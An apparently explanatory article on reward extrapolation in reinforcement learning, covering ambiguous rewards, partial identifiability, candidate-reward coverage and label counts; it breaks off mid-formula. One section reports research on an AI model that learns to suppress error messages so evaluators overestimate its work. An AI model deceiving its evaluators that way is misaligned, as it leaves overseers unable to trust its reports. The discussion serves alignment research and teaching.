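# One correct reward model or many candidates: how to extend an ambiguous objective to new situations

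## Two responses to an ambiguous reward

A reward function scores situations or actions by how good they are. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, designers express the goal as a reward function, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that earns high scores. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. The usual symbols are s for a state of the environment, a for an action, r for a reward and π for a policy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) also uses them.

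For a board game, designers can write the reward by hand: one point for a win, none for a loss. Nobody can do that for an instruction like "be helpful", so engineers collect data about what people want and fit a reward function to it. The result is a reward model, usually a neural network. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe for language models. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the formula that ties scores to choices:

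P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for prompt x. On the right, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Lambert regards the learned score as at best a proxy for what people want, and one prone to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

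A reward model learns from a limited set of situations, and the agent will later encounter others. A difference between the two sets is called a distribution shift. The model can score every training example as its designers intended and still score the new situations wrongly, because the examples weren't enough to determine the correct scores for those situations.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining the company Aligned AI, gives his standard example of an ambiguous reward in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). An AI learns its reward from videos of happy humans, perhaps with some lower-reward videos of sad humans. One reward function that fits these data is "make humans happy". Another is "make videos of happy humans". The two give identical scores on the training videos, because every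 happy face in them belonged to a happy person. In new situations their scores can differ. Only the first rewards the happiness of a person whom nobody films, and only the second rewards a synthetic video of a smiling person who doesn't exist. A powerful AI that maximised the second might fill the universe with such videos.

More videos of the same sort would not help, because both functions would fit those as well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that several reward functions often remain consistent with a data source even when the data are infinite. It adds that this ambiguity does no harm if all the compatible functions lead to the same outcome. For example, if the AI only had to rank genuine recordings by how happy the people in them looked, it would not matter which of the two rewards it had learned.

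### Selection and coverage

Reward extrapolation means extending a reward from the situations where someone learned it to situations where the data no longer determine it. The intended reward is the function that the designers would endorse in the new situations. A candidate reward is any function that fits the training data about as well as the intended reward does. In the example, "make humans happy" is presumably the intended reward and "make videos of happy humans" is a rival candidate.

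One response is selection, in which the designer tries to find the intended reward and trains on that alone. Ordinary training already does this, though not deliberately. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) observe that standard methods settle on one of the explanations that fit, usually the one based on the most salient features, and leave the others unexplored. In the happy-humans case, this tendency favors the wrong reward. The reward really did come from videos, so a reward defined on videos fits perfectly, and Armstrong thinks it will always be the best explanation of the training data. He expects "make humans happy" to rank somewhat lower, but still far above explanations that tie the data to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He told AXRP that he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

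The other response, coverage, is to learn a set of candidate rewards varied enough to include the intended one. Lee and colleagues give the basic argument for it in terms of classifiers. If many functions do equally well on the training distribution, that distribution provides no reason to prefer one over another, so a reasonable state of belief should cover as many of them as possible.

The set of candidates has two uses. One is to help choose a single candidate: someone shows the AI, or its designers, a case on which the candidates disagree, and uses the answer to pick one. Lee and colleagues do this with image classifiers and a handful of labels. The other is to have the agent act on the whole set. For instance, an agent that maximised a conservative mix of the two rewards, such as the sum of their logarithms, would make a great many videos of happy humans but would also make a great many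 humans happy. Nobody has to know which candidate is correct, but the mix must include the intended reward. Armstrong himself told AXRP that conservative combination was "more a placeholder than a full method".

So "selection" can mean either an alternative to coverage or a possible second stage of it. People who prefer one or the other disagree largely about where the difficulty lies. Armstrong thought it lay in producing the candidates. In his view, an AI that hesitates between happy humans and videos of happy humans has solved most of the problem, because a designer can simply tell it which one was meant. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, objected that somebody still has to filter out the crazy extrapolations, and Armstrong agreed. The concession matters because a list of every function that fits the data certainly includes the intended reward but is useless. The set has to be varied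 enough to contain the right candidate and small enough to use.

Armstrong's toy example uses images in which one handwritten digit sits above another. In training, a zero always sits on a zero and a one on a one. People see two features that could determine the label, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of the top zero, or any other fragment, could also determine it, so the labelled images support hundreds of candidates. The distinction between top and bottom digit becomes the one worth keeping only when the AI sees unlabelled images with a zero above a one. Images that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another would require different candidates. The labelled images alone therefore cannot determine which candidates to keep, because that depends partly on the new situations.

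### Two meanings of "span"

Writers on this subject often say that the candidates should "span" the possibilities, and they use the word in two senses. In the looser sense, a set spans the plausible readings if it contains each of them or something close to it. Lee and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense when they describe twenty linear classifiers, trained on a two-dimensional toy problem, that together span the dividing lines the data allow.

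In the stricter sense, from linear algebra, the span of candidates R₁, …, Rₙ is the set of all sums w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ, for any weights. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the set shrinks to the convex hull, which contains all weighted averages of the candidates.

A small calculation shows how far the two senses can differ. Write H for "make humans happy" and V for "make videos of happy humans", and suppose that training produces two candidates that are both muddles:

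A = 0.7H + 0.3V

B = 0.3H + 0.7V

Neither A nor B is the intended reward H, so a designer who has to pick one of them cannot pick H. But H is in their span, since H = 1.75A − 0.75B. It is outside their convex hull because the weight on B is negative. A method that fits weights freely to some extra labels could therefore recover H, but one that only averages A and B could not.

All of these mixtures also fit the training data, because any combination of H and V whose weights sum to one gives the same score as H and V wherever they agree. Two candidates therefore produce infinitely many more, and a designer who wants to use these mixtures has to find the weights. It is better to call the looser sense "coverage" and reserve "span" for the stricter one.

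### Where the question came from

In December 2021, Armstrong offered other researchers 50 dollars for the first relevant reference on this problem and 100 dollars for the best (*$100/$50 rewards for good references*). His test case was CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, the coin always lies at the far right of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go to the far right" earn the same reward. He wanted a neural-network design that would generate both rewards from the game data, with no previous knowledge of the setting. He would also have accepted two independent policies, since one could tell them apart by moving the coin to the middle of the level.

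Armstrong's request ruled out two kinds of method. One was a Bayesian method that starts with a list of reward functions and discards those that don't fit, which he called trivially easy. The other was a method in the style of inverse reinforcement learning (which infers a reward from behaviour) that starts with a list of features already including the coin and the right-hand side. In both cases, a person has done the hard part before the algorithm starts by thinking of the intended reward and putting it, or its ingredients, on the list.

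In one reply, Oliver Daniels pointed to an existing technique, the ensemble of reward models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* recounts that the original version of learning from human feedback used several reward models for the same task and asked people about the comparisons on which the models disagreed most. Daniels doubted that such an ensemble would be diverse enough to learn both "go right" and "go to coin". Nothing in ordinary training makes the members vary. These two reward models would also predict the same reward on every training level, so the usual measures of diversity, which compare predictions, would probably show no difference between them.

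In 2022 Armstrong divided the problem into generating the possible extrapolations and then choosing among them. He prioritized generating them, both because it has to happen first and because he suspected that for some concepts, such as "liberty", the choice would have no unambiguous answer. He told AXRP that people often thought he was relying on human feedback to make the choice. He said that asking a human was a stopgap for current systems and ultimately would not work.

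Later papers use two of his terms. Model splintering happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down because the world, or the agent's model of it, has changed. Value extrapolation means extending a value, goal or reward function across such a break while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with the definition of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to measure and coincided with everything else people meant by the word. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest them for killing their patients.

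### Three sources of ambiguity

In the examples so far, the designers know what they want but have failed to convey it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the general form of this the value generalization problem. A person has values about a vast range of outcomes but reveals only some of them. Even if an AI matches the revealed values perfectly, its values about everything else remain undetermined. For example, de Font-Reaulx does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. His preference already exists, and the AI lacks only the data, which it could get by asking him. He argues that an AI could often do without the question, because people value most things for the sake of other things. Anyone who knows that he values his health can work out his view of scorpions. This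 argument gives some hope for selection, provided that the AI has the more basic values right.

Disagreement between people is a different problem. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier research showing that annotators, the people who supply the judgments, may disagree because of ambiguous wording, differing interpretations or plural values, and not only because of error. The standard method still pools their judgments into one reward. If half of them want blunt answers and half want gentle ones, each half may have a definite intended reward, and more data will only confirm the split. Selecting one candidate reward then favors one group over the other. *Hidden Consensus* warns that methods designed to respect diversity can do the same if they collapse several acceptable alternatives into one target.

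Sometimes there is no settled fact about what anyone intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, collect sixty years of evidence that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that the same people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues took two datasets of human ratings and removed the annotators who contradicted themselves most. The majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They accept that many comparisons do rest on stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, and that the problem lies mainly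 with value-laden questions.

Designers' own intentions can also be unsettled. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that nobody observes an intention directly, and that unless someone fixes it before the outcome is known, almost any harm can later count as "unintended". His example is an AI that invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It did well by the intentions of the time, but if Transformers later caused severe harm, someone judging only by consequences could call the same system misaligned. Großmann also separates deciding what the target should be from finding out what people want, and adds that the target changes, partly because AI systems change their users' preferences.

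Asking the same person again is a simple test that can help tell these cases apart. Someone who has a view but never had the chance to state it will tend to give the same answer twice, as will each of two people who really disagree. Someone with no view may not. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this test can miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both are consistent and they seem to disagree, but they are answering different questions, so the remedy is to ask a better question.

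This distinction affects what either approach can achieve. If data is missing, there is an intended reward to find, and the set of candidates either contains it or does not. If no fact exists, choosing a reward is a decision, not a discovery, and the candidates are interpretations that people could each accept rather than guesses at one right answer. Armstrong told AXRP that he sees no "true essence of human value" for an AI to reach. He thinks the number of human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth is undefined for anyone who has not worked it out. But most of the answers people might give lead neither to a world without art nor to a world without living humans, and an agent that stayed within that range would not need to know the exact number.

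## What data can and cannot reveal about a reward

Ambiguity that remains even with unlimited data is called partial identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible under the most common kinds of data. They assume that the data are unlimited and that human behaviour matches the learning algorithm's model of it. Their results are therefore upper limits on what the data can reveal, and a real algorithm with a finite dataset will learn less.

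### When the data are enough

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f from a reward function to the data it would produce. If R\* is the intended reward, then for demonstrations, f(R\*) is the behaviour of an expert who pursues R\*. For comparisons, f(R\*) is how often people who judge by R\* would choose one run of behaviour over another, for every pair of runs. The learning algorithm receives f(R\*), not R\* itself. A reasonable algorithm ends up with some reward R′ that fits the data, meaning that f(R′) = f(R\*).

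The invariance partition of f puts two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the same group if and only if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Unlimited data would narrow the candidates to the group that contains R\*, but could not distinguish between the reward functions in that group.

An application is a second function, g, which takes a reward and returns whatever the designer wants from it, such as the best policy in some environment. The data are enough for the application exactly when, for every pair of rewards R′ and R\*,

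f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*).

If all candidate rewards that produce the same data need the same output, the choice among them makes no difference. Otherwise, at least two candidates produce the same data but need different outputs. An algorithm computes the same output from the same data, so if it is right for one of these candidates, it is wrong for the other, however cleverly it processes the data. A different algorithm may pick a different candidate, but just as many candidates will fit the data.

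### Changes that leave no trace

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes one can make to a reward without changing the data. The oldest known is potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and Φ assigns any number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The new reward adds 9 for entering the kitchen and subtracts 10 for leaving it one step later. Discounting reduces that 10 to 9 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel. Over a whole run, the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

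S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average fixed:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

E is the average over the next states S′, weighted by each state's probability in the environment. If an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either room has the same average as rewards of −54 for the first and 56 for the second.

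Positive scaling, R₂ = cR₁ with c > 0, only changes the units. The reward for a transition that never occurs in the data can take any value, which Skalse and colleagues call a mask.

### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

A perfect expert's behavior shows which actions are best but not how bad the others are. Every reward that makes the same actions best therefore remains a candidate. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two such rewards can rank suboptimal policies differently in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions.

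An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who makes none, provided the mistakes follow a known pattern. In the usual Boltzmann-rational model, the expert takes better actions more often, so the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. The reward is then ambiguous only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates the classical result for rewards that depend only on the state and action, where expert behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping. If the algorithm sees only recorded runs instead of the expert's full policy, the reward is also undetermined on every transition that no run could reach from the starting states.

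The logistic formula that ties choices to scores can also be used to calculate score differences from comparisons. If people prefer one run to another 88% of the time, its score is two points higher. Unlimited comparisons of complete runs therefore determine every difference in total reward. They leave undetermined only a potential that is equal at all starting states and the rewards of unreachable transitions. If people can also compare fragments that begin anywhere, including a single step against no step at all, only the rewards of transitions that the environment makes impossible remain undetermined.

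These favourable results depend on the noise in people's choices. People who never erred would always choose the better run, whether it led by two points or two hundred, so their choices would reveal the order of the runs but not how far apart they were. Knowing that someone ranks A above B and B above C doesn't settle whether to take B for certain or an even gamble between A and C. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons can therefore fail to determine the best policy in an environment that involves chance. Real people's errors are unlikely to follow the logistic formula closely, so the result for noisy comparisons is probably optimistic.

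### When the ambiguity is harmless

Most of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment where it learned the reward. Skalse and Abate show that if the demonstrations are Boltzmann-rational, all the candidate rewards rank policies identically. If the demonstrations come from a perfect expert, the candidates at least agree on the best policies, so a designer who only wants good behaviour in that environment can use any of them.

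This rests on two conditions. The first is that the expert behaves as the algorithm assumes. Skalse and Abate find that an algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert still finds the best policy if the real expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To recover the whole ranking of policies, the algorithm can be wrong only about how noisy the expert is. The assumption of a perfect expert tolerates no error. An algorithm also cannot reliably learn the expert's flaws along with the reward by choosing the simplest explanation, because simplicity does not separate preferences from irrationality.

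The other condition is that the environment stays the same. If the odds for the action that leads to one of two rooms shift from 50:50 to 60:40 in deployment, the harmless candidate with rewards of −54 and 56 now averages 0.6 × (−54) + 0.4 × 56 = −10, while the intended reward still averages 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever average rewards we choose for the states and actions whose odds have changed, some candidate has those averages in the new environment. They prove this by solving the same two equations, one for each set of odds.

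Skalse and Abate extend this to the discount factor. The kitchen reward above was neutral for an agent with γ = 0.9, but an agent with γ = 0.8 discounts the penalty for leaving to 8, and so gains 1 from each brief visit.

These are worst cases. If the odds moved only to 50.1:49.9, a candidate would need rewards of about −5,500 and 5,500 to produce the same average of −10, and few learning algorithms would select it over a flat reward of 1. A designer can also exclude S′-redistribution by requiring the reward to ignore the next state, but this is safe only if the intended reward ignores it too. Comparing finished runs also avoids the problem, because the people comparing them see which room the agent ended up in.

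### A corridor with a coin

A more ordinary failure needs no extreme numbers. Shrink the CoinRun game to a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays. In training the coin always lies on square 5, so the same two rewards fit:

- R_coin pays 1 for every step that ends on the coin's square.
- R_end pays 1 for every step that ends on square 5.

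A state consists of the agent's square and the coin's square. In training, the coin is always on square 5, so the two rewards agree on every reachable transition. The best policy under both rewards is to walk right to square 5 and stay there. From square 3, with γ = 0.9, the first step earns nothing and each later step earns 1, for a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9.

The coin is now on square 2. The table gives the best move from each square and the total it earns under the reward in question.

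| Agent's square | Best move for R_coin | Total | Best move for R_end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10 | right | 7.29 |
| 2 | stay | 10 | right | 8.1 |
| 3 | left | 10 | right | 9 |
| 4 | left | 9 | right | 10 |
| 5 | left | 8.1 | stay | 10 |

The policies agree only on square 1. An agent that learned R_end and starts on square 3 walks away from the coin and earns 0 under R_coin instead of a possible 10.

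Transitions with a moved coin are unreachable in training, so the theory does not constrain their rewards at all. Demonstrations cannot determine these rewards, and neither can comparisons of complete training runs or even an exact numerical score for every run. R_coin and R_end are just the two candidates a person would think of. A reward that gives 1 for the coin on square 5 and −1,000 for a coin anywhere else fits the data equally well. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states differ this much, the learned reward will mostly depend on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some explanations over others.

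Comparing fragments can resolve the ambiguity, because a fragment may begin in a state that training never reaches. A designer could place the coin on square 2, record one fragment that ends there and another that ends on square 5, and ask which is better. This works only if the designer thinks to move the coin.

### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

So far we have assumed that the people giving feedback see everything that matters to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, an evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and compares runs by their expected total reward under that belief. Standard training ignores any difference between that belief and what happened, so it learns how good each run looks to the evaluator.

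Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. When the log contains no message about a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator is too trusting, training rewards hiding errors. They call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better by making people overestimate its work more than they otherwise would. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to stop people underestimating it. In another example, an assistant prints long logs that the user would prefer not to read, because a sceptical user assumes that any step missing from the log was skipped. Suppose each situation always produces the same observation, and standard training leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal. Lang and colleagues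 prove that this policy must show at least one of the two faults relative to a truly optimal policy that the training rejects.

An obvious repair is to tell the algorithm what the evaluator believes. If G is the true total reward of each run, the candidates are then all the functions

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is any change that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, for every observation, and that some reward on individual states could produce. Sometimes no such G′ exists apart from zero, and the feedback determines everything that matters. The example with the long logs is of this kind.

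In the example with hidden errors, the reward remains ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely and values the open installation at 10 and the one with suppressed errors at 4. The feedback depends only on the average, 7, so a reward with the values swapped fits just as well, and it favours suppression. The arithmetic is the same as in S′-redistribution, where the agent could not exploit the difference because chance picked the outcome. In this example, the agent can exploit it by choosing whether to suppress errors.

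Lang and colleagues tested the repair with a simulated evaluator in four versions of these examples. Standard training did not find the optimal policy in any of them. Training that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted leftover ambiguity, and they attribute the success there to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

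Nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about every possible run. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple, valid or vulnerable to attack. A belief model then records which features each run has, which features the evaluator believes it has, and which rewards on features are allowed. In one of their examples, an evaluator overlooks a vulnerability, and none of the other samples appears to contain one. The feedback therefore gives no information about how the evaluator values vulnerabilities, and a reward that favours them is consistent with it. If the evaluator also sees one sample with a vulnerability that they do notice, the ambiguity disappears, even though they still misjudge the first sample, provided the belief model records that misjudgement.

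Lang and Forré also relax the requirement for an exact model. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true reward and feedback that the other can. A designer who doesn't know the true model can use a broader one that covers it, which is in effect a family of possible models. This applies the coverage idea to what evaluators believe, and it has a similar drawback. The broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. If the broader model leaves none, any reward that fits the feedback gives the correct totals.

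An example with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees only from below, shows how a broad model can leave the reward ambiguous. A broad model that treats every arrangement as distinct, but requires mirrored or rotated arrangements to have equal rewards, covers the true model and leaves no ambiguity. Without that requirement, it still covers the true model but no longer distinguishes a reward for pressing in one place from a reward for pressing in its mirror image. A broad model is therefore of little use without some correct restriction on the rewards.

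For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest building the broad model from the internal representations of a large AI model, perhaps prompted to consider each input as a typical human evaluator would. They call the step that imitates human beliefs the most speculative part, and they report no experiments on it.

### Which extra data narrow the set

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other allows. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they expect data from several environments to help more.

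With finite data, different types of feedback complement each other more than this suggests. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one probability distribution over rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together. In a small grid world, demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left most other squares uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes overvalued squares that runs often passed through. Ratings identified the goal and little else, and stops identified the dangerous areas. Combining all four gave an estimate close to the true reward.

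Baur and colleagues simulated both the tasks and the feedback. Training on all four types of feedback gave the best or nearly the best policy in four of the six tasks. When they corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stops in two of the grid worlds, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance, while methods trained only on the corrupted type fell to as little as 10%. Corrupting the demonstrations still reduced the combined method to between 38% and 50% of its performance. Part of the combined method's overall advantage comes from having more data. With the total amount of feedback held fixed, one informative type often beat a mixture in the grid worlds, though mixtures matched or beat the best single type in the continuous-control tasks.

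None of this would help in the corridor if every demonstration, comparison, rating and stop came from a run with the coin on square 5. Each such run has the same value under R_coin as under R_end, so no combination of the data can distinguish the two rewards. To do that, the designer needs data from a corridor with the coin somewhere else.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their condition concerns the linear span of the feature differences that runs in an environment can produce. In the corridor, the reward can be written as w₁ × (on the coin) + w₂ × (on square 5). The two features always occur together in training, so the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. R_coin (weights 1 and 0), R_end (0 and 1) and a reward with weights 3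 and −2 therefore all fit. Once the coin lies on square 2, many noisy comparisons between standing there and standing on square 5 give the difference w₁ − w₂, which together with the sum determines both weights.

Earlier work had found the same for demonstrations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which demonstrations from experts pursuing the same reward in at least two sufficiently different environments determine that reward up to an added constant. An exact match can't be expected from finite data, so *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires only that behaviour optimal for the learned reward be nearly optimal for the true one across a range of environments.

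More recently, Larian and colleagues built an algorithm that first picks environments whose runs expose different constraints on the reward, then picks feedback within them. They generated 50 environments in each of two simulated domains and held out 10 for testing. With the same number of queries as a method that sampled at random, the algorithm performed as well as the optimal policy in the held-out grid worlds and almost as well in a domain with lava to avoid. Its advantage over random sampling didn't come from using more environments, since with demonstrations in the grid worlds it drew on 4.3 on average, compared with 5.2 for random sampling.

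The best type of feedback depended on the number of queries. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed the set of candidate rewards most, because each one implies that the expert's path is better than every alternative. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it most, because they can rank any two runs. Random comparisons did poorly in the lava domain because two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in whether they touched lava. Emergency stops did better there.

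Larian and colleagues' algorithm acts as a teacher who already knows the true reward, but a designer with an ambiguous objective doesn't know it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by letting the learner choose where to request demonstrations. The learner first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward, then requests demonstrations where they should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a reward that transfers, and the guaranteed upper limit on how many it needs does not increase with the number of available environments.

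The two-weight calculation for the corridor also depends on a list of features that already includes the coin and the right-hand end. Armstrong's request excluded this kind of help. Without such a list, data with the coin on square 2 determine the reward when the coin is there, but do not narrow down the reward when the coin is on square 3.

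## How many candidates and how many labels are needed

In the corridor, the coin can move from square 5 to any of four other squares, and the agent can stand on any of five, which makes 20 states that training never reaches. To keep the counting simple, suppose a reward assigns either 0 or 1 to each step, depending on the state in which the step ends. The training data don't determine the value for any of the 20 states, so 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rewards, including R_coin and R_end, fit the data perfectly.

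A thousand candidates would cover less than 0.1% of these rewards. Even if the designer accepts up to two mistakes, guaranteeing a good enough candidate would take at least 4,970 of them, because each is within two mistakes of only 211 possible rewards (itself, 20 that differ in one state and 190 that differ in two). Every further ambiguous state doubles the number of possible rewards, so a small set of candidates can be enough only if something else has already ruled out nearly all of those rewards.

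### Ignoring differences that will not come up

Lee and colleagues call the full set of candidates the ε-optimal set:

F^ε = {f ∈ F : L_p(f) ≤ ε}

Here F contains every function the learning algorithm could produce, L_p(f) is the average loss of f on the training distribution p, and ε is a small tolerance. For a neural network, this set is far too large to list, partly because functions can differ on inputs that nobody will ever encounter.

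The designer can remove those differences with unlabelled target data, a set D of examples from the new situations without the right answers. Two functions f and g are treated as equal if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. With yes-or-no labels, this leaves at most 2^|D| groups of equal functions, where |D| is the number of examples. If the designer of the corridor agent learns that the coin will only ever move to square 2 or square 3, only ten states matter, and the million rewards fall into 1,024 groups.

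The designer still doesn't know which group is right. The grouping also depends on the sample, so two rewards that counted as equal may give different values if the coin later turns up on square 4. The number of groups still grows exponentially with the number of examples, so a realistic target set of several thousand images allows more labellings than anyone could train candidates for.

### Candidates can all differ and all be useless

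Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that spreading candidates widely guarantees very little, so a modest number of them may not be enough. For any N test inputs with yes-or-no labels, there is a set of 2N − 1 candidates that all fit the training data, yet any two of them agree on at most half of the test inputs and none gets more than half of the test inputs right.

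With four test inputs whose correct labels are 0000, these seven candidates are an example:

0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111

The first six each get two labels right, and the last gets none. Any two of the seven agree on at most two inputs, so the set passes the test for diversity. But even a designer who could always identify the best candidate would do no better than by tossing a coin.

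The general proof uses the Hadamard code, a collection of 2N strings of N bits in which any two strings differ in at least N/2 places. We pick one string and find the places where it differs from the correct labels. We then flip the bits in those places in every string, so that the chosen string matches the correct labels. The distances between strings stay the same because every string is flipped in the same places. The other 2N − 1 strings are the candidates, and each differs from the correct labels in at least half of the places.

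One of the candidates is the exact opposite of the truth (1111 in the example), and a designer who noticed this could reverse it. Without that candidate, no weighted combination of the others recovers the truth. If we write the labels as 1 and −1, each remaining candidate is orthogonal to the correct labelling, which therefore lies outside their span.

The theorem assumes that the learning algorithm can represent every labelling of the test inputs, as a large enough neural network can. It measures diversity only by how often pairs of candidates agree. It also requires a Hadamard code to exist for the number of test inputs, as it does when that number is a power of two. For more than two classes, Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result when the number of classes is a prime q and the number of test inputs is a power of q, with 1/q in place of one half.

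The theorem shows only that such a bad set exists, and training may never produce it. Benoit and colleagues point out that in practice two candidates have often been enough, even on test sets with far more than two inputs. They explain that the candidates were diverse and also biased towards rules that carry over to the new inputs.

### What rules out the rest

That bias comes from the learning algorithm, meaning the network's architecture, its earlier training and the way it learns. To check this, Benoit and colleagues trained two networks, from different random starting points, on the labels a candidate assigns and measured how often the two agreed on unseen inputs. High agreement means that the candidate is a rule the algorithm learns readily. The candidates from two diversification methods were rules of this kind. Replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by up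 to 20 percentage points, and learning more candidates did not recover the loss.

A preference for simple rules can eliminate many candidates. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study rules that depend on only k of n available features. In the corridor example, the two features are being on the coin and being on square 5. Of the million rewards, only four fit the training data and depend on nothing else: R_coin, R_end, a reward given only when both features hold, and a reward given when either does. If the reward may depend on only one feature, only R_coin and R_end remain.

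Searching for the right features adds little to the number of training examples needed. Aaronson and colleagues prove that this number needs to grow only with k log n, plus a term for how complicated the rules on those k features can be. With 1,000 features there are almost 500,000 pairs to consider, but k log n is only about 14 (using natural logarithms). Their guarantee covers new situations in which the features used by the learned rule and by the true rule are distributed as they were in training. It doesn't cover the corridor, where the two features stop matching once the coin moves, so sparsity reduces a million candidates to two but provides no way to choose between them.

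It also matters who chooses the features. Aaronson and colleagues discuss a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946 about the word "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems simpler to us, but people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words would find "green" more complicated, because they would need a date to define it. Preferring few features therefore helps only if the features resemble the concepts people care about.

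Training candidates to disagree can produce the wrong kind of variety when the learning algorithm's inductive biases are a poor match for the task. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) warn in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that candidates may learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still doing well on the training data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that losses that produced useful diversity on images did not appear to help with language models, and suggests that the missing piece is a way to isolate structured subsets of the data.

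### The price of choosing

Suppose a designer has K candidates and wants to find the best one. The designer labels m random inputs from the new situations, measures each candidate's error rate on them, and picks the candidate with the lowest rate. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the true error rates of the best and second-best candidates, and let Δ = ℓ₂ − ℓ₁.

This works if every measured rate is within Δ/2 of the true one. The best candidate then measures below ℓ₁ + Δ/2, and every other candidate measures above ℓ₂ − Δ/2, which is the same number. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random samples strays from its true value, the probability that one candidate's measurement is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2e^(−mΔ²/2). The probability that this happens to any of the K candidates is at most K times as large. Setting 2Ke^(−mΔ²/2) equal to an acceptable risk of failure δ and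 solving for m gives

m = 2 ln(2K/δ) / Δ²

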